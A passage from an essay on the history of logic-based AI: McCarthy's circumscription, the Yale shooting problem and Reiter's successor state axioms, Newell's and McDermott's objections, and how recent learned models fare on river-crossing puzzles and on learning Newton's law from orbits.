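The technique extends to knowledge about other people's knowledge, but it needs an extra step. Suppose Pat knows whether Mike knows the combination. The formula knows(mike, Combination(Safe1)) cannot go inside another "knows", because its value is only true or false, and Pat would then have to know either every true statement or none. McCarthy therefore introduced a capitalised function, *Knows*, whose value is a proposition. There can be many different true propositions, so Pat can know one without knowing them all. McCarthy admitted that a theory containing both *mike* and *Mike* was not pretty.

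McCarthy had not formalised the sense of "can" in which Mike can open a safe because he knows its combination. He also had no adequate way for a program to conclude that it does *not* know something. A robot that hasn't yet worked out a combination might succeed by thinking longer, but if it can establish that no amount of thinking will help, it should go and look for the combination. People easily recognise when more thinking won't help. When asked whether the President is standing, sitting or lying down at this moment, they say they don't know, and they don't accept the suggestion that they should think harder.

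McCarthy believed that circumscription would be the key to showing that a program does not know the answer to a question. The program would pick out the facts that seem relevant and then show that they are compatible with every answer. It could not use all its beliefs for this, because they would probably contain a contradiction. *Circumscriptive Ignorance* (Konolige, 1982) formalised part of this reasoning and applied it to the Wise Man Puzzle, in which men have to work out the colour of the spots on their own foreheads from what the others fail to work out. Perlis's *Autocircumscription* later reformulated circumscription so that a reasoner could sometimes determine that a sentence is not among its own conclusions.

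### The Yale shooting problem

In the 1980s McCarthy applied circumscription to the frame problem. He proposed a single general rule that facts stay true when an event happens, unless they are *abnormal* with respect to that event. Circumscribing "abnormal" would minimize the exceptions.

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University tried this on a very small example, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), they gave four axioms:

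1. In the initial situation, S0, a person is alive.
2. After a "load" event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded and a "shoot" event happens, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that event.
4. Any fact that is true before an event, and not abnormal with respect to it, is true afterwards.

Someone loads the gun, waits for a while and then shoots. No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

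| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The only abnormality | being alive, when the shot happens | being loaded, when the wait happens |

Every model has at least one abnormality. If the gun is still loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal for the person's being alive. If it is not loaded in S2, a fact that was true in S1 has ceased to be true, which is an abnormality by axiom 4. Circumscription rejects a model only if another model has some but not all of its abnormalities and no others. A model with only the first abnormality and a model with only the second therefore both remain, so the program can conclude only that the person ends up alive or dead.

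The difficulty, according to Hanks and McDermott, is that circumscription ignores which event came earlier. Someone who starts at S0 and assumes at each step that things are normal arrives at the intended model, which people prefer. Working backwards from S3 leads to the other model, in which the gun becomes unloaded for no apparent reason. Hanks and McDermott found the same problem when they replaced circumscription with Raymond Reiter's default logic or McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic.

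They concluded that the real theory of the reasoning is the criterion that picks out the right model, and that someone has to find and justify this criterion separately for each kind of problem. They thought that later restating it as a circumscription axiom adds little, and that "no one really wants to know what follows from circumscription axioms".

McCarthy replied to an earlier report on this work in January 1986, in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He thought the report raised important problems, but he was surprised that its conclusions about logic were so general and pessimistic when they rested on so little evidence. He suggested that different axioms might solve the problem, such as ones that treated causes as objects. To show that logic could not do it, he wrote, one would have to find a general property of the reasoning that systems based on logic lack. Researchers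 had found such a property once before, when they discovered that common sense was nonmonotonic and everything they had previously regarded as logic was monotonic.

He also denied that circumscription has to produce a single minimal model. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, a program should draw no conclusion about whether Richard Nixon, who was both, is a pacifist. This is right about Nixon but doesn't help with the gun, where people have no doubt about the answer. McCarthy conceded that he had not answered the main problem.

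### The repairs

Hanks and McDermott already knew of two proposals. Yoav Shoham preferred models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer in the shooting example. Vladimir Lifschitz devised a version of circumscription that minimises abnormality one point at a time, so that a programmer can give priority to earlier events. Andrew Baker later corrected McCarthy's circumscription policy (the choice of what to minimise and what may vary), and the corrected version handled the shooting example, according to *Reasoning about Action* (2011).

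Reiter's repair of 1991 dispensed with nonmonotonic reasoning. It combined ideas from Andrew Haas, Edwin Pednault and Lenhart Schubert, as *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) recounts. Reiter wrote one axiom for each fluent, stating exactly when it is true after any action. For the shooting example, with ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and ↔ for "if and only if", the axioms are:

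Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)

Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it or it was loaded already. The person is alive afterwards if and only if he was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun.

A program works backwards from the end to find out whether the person survives. By the second axiom, he is alive after the shot only if the gun was not loaded just before it. By the first axiom, the gun was loaded just before the shot if it was loaded before the wait, which it was, because the preceding action was loading it. So the person dies. The model in which the gun unloads itself violates the first axiom, so it is no longer a model.

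These *successor state axioms* also reduce the number of statements needed. Ten actions and twenty fluents might have required 200 statements in the 1969 formalism, but they need only twenty of Reiter's axioms. The axioms satisfy the robot test as McCarthy wrote it, because the program reaches its conclusions by ordinary deduction.

The conjecture is still there, but the designer makes it instead of the program. When he writes "if and only if", he asserts that the axiom covers every way the fluent can change. If he later discovers that a safety catch can unload the gun, he has to rewrite the axiom because the new fact contradicts it. McCarthy had wanted the Advice Taker to accept such facts without rewriting.

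Reiter's solution has other limits. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) points out that a fluent's axiom can become very long if thousands or millions of actions affect the fluent. According to *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, the solution also assumes that there are no general constraints on what can be true together, such as that two blocks can't each be on top of the other. Such constraints are a common source of indirect effects.

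Another of Reiter's ideas came back into favour because of indirect effects. In 1980 he had proposed a "frame default", which lets one conclude that something true before an action is still true afterwards, if one can consistently assume so. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested this rule. When they restated their example in default logic, they used a default that minimised abnormality, as McCarthy had. Researchers nevertheless came to doubt that default logic could solve the frame problem.

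In 1987 researchers discovered that rules in the programming language Prolog behave much like Reiter's defaults, and this led to fast programs for reasoning with them. In these programs a rule works in only one direction. A program can use the rule "shooting a loaded gun kills" to infer a death, but it cannot use the rule to infer from someone's survival that the gun was empty. That backward step produced the unintended model. By 2001 the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre if parts of its control system failed. The designers stated only the direct effect of flipping a switch and let the program derive the rest from a description of the system. Lifschitz explains that this would have been hard with axioms like Reiter's from 1991.

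McCarthy was therefore right that the shooting example did not show that logic is incapable of this reasoning, though Hanks and McDermott were right about minimising abnormality in general. In their survey *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) report that researchers now generally agree on the need to exclude changes that no action caused, rather than simply minimise change.

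The frame problem is largely solved as a problem of writing down the effects of actions in logic. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), a review of the field, counts this among the field's major milestones and describes the solutions in several formalisms as elegant. These solutions start from a description of what each action does. The qualification problem is whether such a description can ever be complete, and Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues attribute it to the fact that any representation leaves out part of the world. McCarthy hoped in 1977 that a good solution to the qualification problem would also solve the frame problem, but researchers solved the frame problem largely by setting the qualification problem aside.

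### Events that happen together

Researchers have made less progress on concurrent events, which McCarthy had called the most difficult problem on his list. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use the example of a table with a glass of water on it. Lifting the left side and then the right has a different result from lifting both at once. One solution is to treat every combination of actions as a separate action with its own effects. This works with the existing formalisms, but ten actions give 1,023 combinations, and the effects of each must be specified separately unless a general rule can derive them. Others have extended the situation formalism to include time and concurrency.

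Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque also extended Reiter's solution to actions that change what an agent knows, such as reading a thermometer. They took their account of knowledge from epistemic logic, a branch of modal logic, rather than from McCarthy's concepts.

The table is an easy case because the robot knows that someone is lifting both sides. McCarthy was more concerned about a robot that has only vague information about what else is happening, in a world where time is continuous. The survey allows for events the agent does not control and may not know about, but, like much of the field, it assumes that time advances in separate steps.

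## Objections to the division, and the test of learned models

### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), Allen Newell divided the problem much as McCarthy had. Newell had helped to build the Logic Theory Machine and the General Problem Solver, and the paper was the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as the voltages in its circuits, the bits those voltages stand for, and the symbols a program handles. They can understand each level on its own or build it out of the level below. Newell proposed another level above the program, the *knowledge level*. At this level, a system has only goals, actions and knowledge, and it obeys one law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge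 is whatever an observer can attribute to the agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. For example, if a woman knows where a restaurant is and wants to meet a friend there, the friend can predict, without knowing how her brain works, that she will turn up.

Such predictions often fail, and Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete". At this level, someone who knows a set of axioms counts as knowing everything that follows from them, but no one actually knows all those consequences. Explaining why a person misses a theorem or forgets a telephone number requires the symbol level, where finding anything takes time. Newell summed up the relation between the two levels by saying that representation equals knowledge plus access.

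Newell made an observation close to McCarthy's robot test. When programmers say a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of processing by the existing program would produce the right move. He also sorted the field's achievements by whether they contributed knowledge. MYCIN, a medical consultation program, mainly contributed an account of what medical experts know. Hans Berliner's backgammon program improved radically because he found a better way to evaluate positions, which added nothing to what anyone had written down about backgammon.

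Newell saw that his view resembled McCarthy and Hayes's, and he found "considerable merit" in their position. But he objected that McCarthy confused the question of whether a piece of knowledge can be adequately represented at all with the question of how to represent it in logic. Models, pictures and remembered scenes can also represent knowledge.

In McCarthy's example, a program is told that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but report that it can't determine whether Pat knows Mary's number. The two safes present the same difficulty. McCarthy wrote the example in May 1977 in his answers to Bobrow and McCarthy's *Panel Questions* (1977), not in his lecture. The answers were for a panel at the same conference. The proceedings printed the panel separately as Bobrow,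 Hendrix and colleagues' *Knowledge Representation* (1977), with Newell as a co-author.

Newell thought the difficulty disappears if the program contains a simple model of Pat that has its own memory. Pat's memory has an entry for Mike's number. The fact that Mary's number is the same is stored only in the program's memory, so the program has no reason to conclude that Pat knows it. Newell admitted that the case is harder if the program has only the information that Pat knows either Mike's number or his address, because then it can't determine what to put in Pat's memory. He answered that the program should store a description of the model instead of a particular model, as it would for a box known to be painted either red or blue inside.

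But logic was designed to handle descriptions containing "either … or". Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, made this point with an example of three blocks in a row. The first is green, the third is blue, and the colour of the middle one isn't given. There must still be a green block next to a block that isn't green. If the middle block is green, it is next to the blue one, and if it isn't, it is next to the green one. A picture of the row would have to give the middle block some colour. Moore knew of no system that could reason like this without being explicitly based on logic. Since McCarthy regarded partial knowledge as the normal condition of a robot, Newell's solution covers only the easy cases.

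Newell's charge is fairer as a criticism of the robot test than of McCarthy's general views, because the test counts only knowledge in the form of sentences. In his answers for the panel, McCarthy wrote that an Advice Taker would compile most of its information into "more purpose-oriented internal forms" before using it. Newell recalled that he once publicly suggested to McCarthy that logic was for analysing knowledge and not for reasoning by intelligent agents, and that McCarthy "denied it flat out". McCarthy could consistently deny this and still expect logic to do only part of the reasoning.

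Newell also thought that the theorem-proving programs of the 1960s had shown the limits of using logic inside a program. Moore blamed their failure on poor control over how rules were applied. Take the rule that a person is Jewish if his or her mother is. A program that works backwards from the question "Is Daniel Jewish?" will check his mother, then her mother, and so on forever, while one that works forwards from the fact that Daniel's maternal grandmother is Jewish needs only two steps. The programs of the 1960s often used every rule in the same direction, regardless of its content. Moore's remedy was to attach advice about use to each fact, or to let the program reason about which direction to take. This preserves a role for logic inside programs, but makes it harder to write down facts without thinking about the program that will use them.

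### McDermott's recantation

Drew McDermott, who had described the Yale shooting problem with Steve Hanks, was a prominent advocate of logic until he published *A Critique of Pure Reason* in 1987. In that paper he argued that researchers could not write down what people know separately from any program that uses it.

McDermott had once been persuaded by the argument for the method he was giving up. The argument was that programs need a great deal of knowledge, which has to be represented somehow, so researchers should work out what that knowledge is before they start programming. This makes sense only if a list of facts has definite consequences before any program draws them. Deduction meets this need, because whether a conclusion follows from the facts doesn't depend on who draws it. But McDermott thought that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who sees an empty soda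 cup and infers how it got there has found a good explanation, but other explanations would also fit the facts. If most reasoning is like this, the conclusions depend on how a program finds and compares explanations, and not only on the list of facts.

McDermott considered six defences of the method. One was to add a second theory describing how to use the first. He replied that a second theory powerful enough to do this would effectively be a program.

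McCarthy drafted his reply in October 1986, before McDermott's paper was in print. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know apart from its use, and attributed this to the lack of a sufficiently general formalism. Even toy worlds still posed serious unsolved problems. He also agreed that the inference from the soda cup involves something besides deduction, but he thought deduction was an essential part of it. In his view, a planner does something very like proving that a plan will work within a simplified model of the situation. The planner needs other kinds of reasoning to decide whether the model fits the world well enough.

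McCarthy gave the example of measuring a building by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing its fall. If the fall takes three seconds, the formula s = ½gt² gives a height of about 44 metres. The calculation is deductive, but choosing that formula and ignoring the wind are matters of common sense.

An unsigned note in McCarthy's files from the same day, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), challenges McDermott's premise. It argues that what matters is which inferences deduction *can* usefully carry out. A person who has never studied geometry sees by intuition that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but this can also be deduced using geometry. Nobody could deduce that a computer program tests for prime numbers until someone invented a mathematical theory of what programs mean. This weakens McDermott's argument considerably, because no list of non-deductive inferences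 can be permanent. It does not show that anyone will develop a theory of soda cups.

McCarthy also tried to answer the objection directly. In his earlier work on circumscription, what to minimise had to be decided case by case, and the program would have to make that decision. In a longer draft in *Logic in AI*, McCarthy (1986) wanted a single standard policy instead, so that the conclusions would depend only on which facts the program took into account. A list of facts would then have had definite consequences even where the reasoning was not deductive.

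He did not have one, and an example from Vladimir Lifschitz shows why it was difficult. Someone tries to put block A on block B, and then to put B on block C. A block can't move if there is another on top of it. Let a₁ mean that the first move succeeds, a₂ that the second does, and ab₁ and ab₂ that something abnormal interferes with them:

¬ab₁ → a₁

a₁ → ¬a₂

¬ab₂ → a₂

People expect the first move to succeed, which leaves A on top of B and prevents the second. But circumscription also permits a model in which the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds. The middle axiom is logically equivalent to a₂ → ¬a₁, so the axioms are symmetric between the two moves, and their logical content alone provides no basis for choosing one over the other. McCarthy concluded that either the notation had to show which event causes which, or the reasoning had to take account of the direction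 in which the axiom was written.

The first of these remedies supports McCarthy's side, because the missing information was a fact about causes that someone could write down. The second supports McDermott's, because it makes an axiom's meaning depend partly on how a program reads it.

Other commentators disagreed about what to do next. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely accepted McDermott's criticisms but thought he had given up too much. He argued that two agents with the same beliefs can behave intelligently or stupidly depending on what they want, so researchers should write down preferences and plans as well as facts, but should still do so before programming. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, took the opposite view, based on their experience with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. They had found that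 much of what experts know is not in textbooks, and that experts reveal it when they see a program do something stupid. This is good evidence about how to discover missing knowledge, but once the expert has explained the mistake, someone can write the explanation down without mentioning the program.

Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought McDermott had missed the worst problem, contradiction. One theory of a nuclear power station may imply that it is safe on a certain day, while another implies that it isn't. Deduction works well inside each theory but cannot decide between them. Organisations settle such conflicts by debate and negotiation.

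Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, offered the best compromise. He credited the advocates of logic with focusing attention on what people know, but he rejected their emphasis on deduction and the theory of meaning they had borrowed from mathematical logic. He also rejected their hope of describing knowledge completely independently of its use, though a description might still serve many uses. He held that the meaning of a concept depends on the inferences a person actually draws with it, so "prime number" means more to a number theorist than it did to him.

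The division survives in the names of two research fields, knowledge representation and automated reasoning.

### Knowledge and its use in the same weights

McCarthy ended his notes on McDermott by writing that the only real way to beat the advocates of logic was to find a different and much better method that "isn't just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who devised a new formalism for expressing general common sense in a communicable form would reintroduce most of logic.

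A learned model uses a different method. It is a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A language model starts with random weights and receives a passage of text with the next word hidden. It assigns a probability to each possible word, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct word more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can answer questions about airports and boats, although nobody has written a list of facts about either or a separate program for reasoning about them. The same weights store the model's information and determine how the model uses it.

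This is close to the approach that McCarthy and Hayes declined to take in 1969, when they warned about evolved programs that their designers did not understand. It also removes their objection to probabilities, because no designer has to supply the numbers.

The robot test does not apply directly to a learned model, because one cannot extract the facts from a network's weights and give them to a faster program. A rough substitute is to see what enables a model to succeed at a task it has failed. If adding a fact to its instructions is enough, the model probably lacked the fact or had failed to recall it. If more time to write out intermediate steps is enough, it probably had the facts already. A user who changes a model's behavior by adding a fact in plain English, without reprogramming it, is doing what McCarthy hoped to do with the Advice Taker.

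While drafting the 1977 lecture, McCarthy doubted that natural language expresses all the facts people reason with. He thought that speakers put only part of an internal structure into words, and that hearers fill in the rest from their own beliefs. Facts that nobody ever utters might be essential for drawing conclusions. If he was right, a program that stored only the kinds of sentences people say would be inadequate however fast it ran.

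A language model learns from text but does not have to store its knowledge as sentences. It can better predict what people will write about a spilled cup of coffee if it has learned regularities about liquids that the writers took for granted. McCarthy's doubt therefore counts more against English as a format for knowledge than against text as a source of it. The doubt is also a problem for his own programme, since facts that people cannot put into words are hard to put into axioms. He thought such facts might be expressible only within a scientific theory far from ordinary language.

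Learned models have met the first half of the challenge. They can converse about a far wider range of everyday matters than any program built from axioms. McCarthy's bet is harder to settle because it was about people devising a formalism, and training produces abilities without one.

### Finding proofs and checking them

In mathematics, learned models are now combined with logic. A model can search for a proof and write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a step is wrong, Lean rejects it and the model can try another.

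The Missouri program of 1969 checked proofs but left the search for them to an ingenious human experimenter. Here Lean checks the proofs, and the learned model replaces the experimenter. The arrangement works because, as Hewitt noted in 1986, a checker needs only the text of a proof and can examine it at a different time and place from its discovery. Nobody can tell from the model's weights why it tried a particular step, but checking the proof does not require those reasons.

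The comparison breaks down because people have already supplied the definitions and axioms from which a mathematical proof starts, so the model's task is mainly search. McCarthy and Hayes wanted the Missouri program to expose missing knowledge about telephones and cars, and nobody has a comparable set of axioms for getting to the airport.

### River crossings

Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested language models on a puzzle similar to McCarthy's missionaries puzzle. Several pairs, each made up of an actor and his agent, have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more. The models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers ran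 each puzzle 25 times and increased the number of pairs until the models failed.

One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost always solved the five-disc version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. That version takes 31 moves. The model failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The researchers suggested that river crossings of this size are rare on the web, so the model's training data contained few examples. A program that kept its rules separate from its search would not depend on earlier examples of the puzzle.

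In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models an explicit procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, but the models still failed at about the same number of discs. By the rough test of adding a fact, they failed because they could not carry out the procedure reliably over many moves, not because they lacked knowledge of it.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the scoring penalised the models for not finding one. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions were longer than the models could output. The first objection is correct and invalidates the results for those crossings. It does not explain why the models failed with three pairs, a puzzle that does have a solution, though a failure by models from early 2025 is weak evidence about later ones.

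The experiment leaves out what interested McCarthy about the puzzle. The researchers stated all the rules, and the simulator had no bridges or leaking boats, which makes the task more like chess. In his answers for the 1977 panel, McCarthy wanted a program to treat the same words differently depending on its circumstances. If it was given them as a puzzle, it should rule out a bridge or missing oars. If it believed it was sitting by a river in the jungle, it should plan as if there were no bridge and the boat had oars, but allow that either assumption could be wrong.

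### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They trained a network with 109 million weights on the paths of planets in about ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains all these paths. It states that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

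The researchers then trained the network further, on a few examples, to predict the force on a planet. These should have been enough if the network had organised what it had learned around Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also used a program to search for a simple formula that matched these predictions. The resulting formula looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

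By Newell's definition, an observer could say this network knew Newton's law as long as its only task was to predict orbits, but not once the task changed. This result would have been less of a problem for McCarthy. He valued explicit facts because, in a phrase Birnbaum quotes, a machine can use them "even for purposes unforeseen by the machine's designer". Someone who has Newton's law as a formula can use it to work out orbits, forces or the height of a building, but the network could use its knowledge of orbits only for the task it had been trained on.

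The network also resembles the empiricist program in McCarthy's Game of Life example, which connects its observations without looking for a world that produces them. But its task was harder than that of McCarthy's physicist, because it could only observe and not experiment. The network was also small, and its first training did not reward it for working out a force. Training on several tasks that all depend on gravity might reward a network more for learning the law they share.
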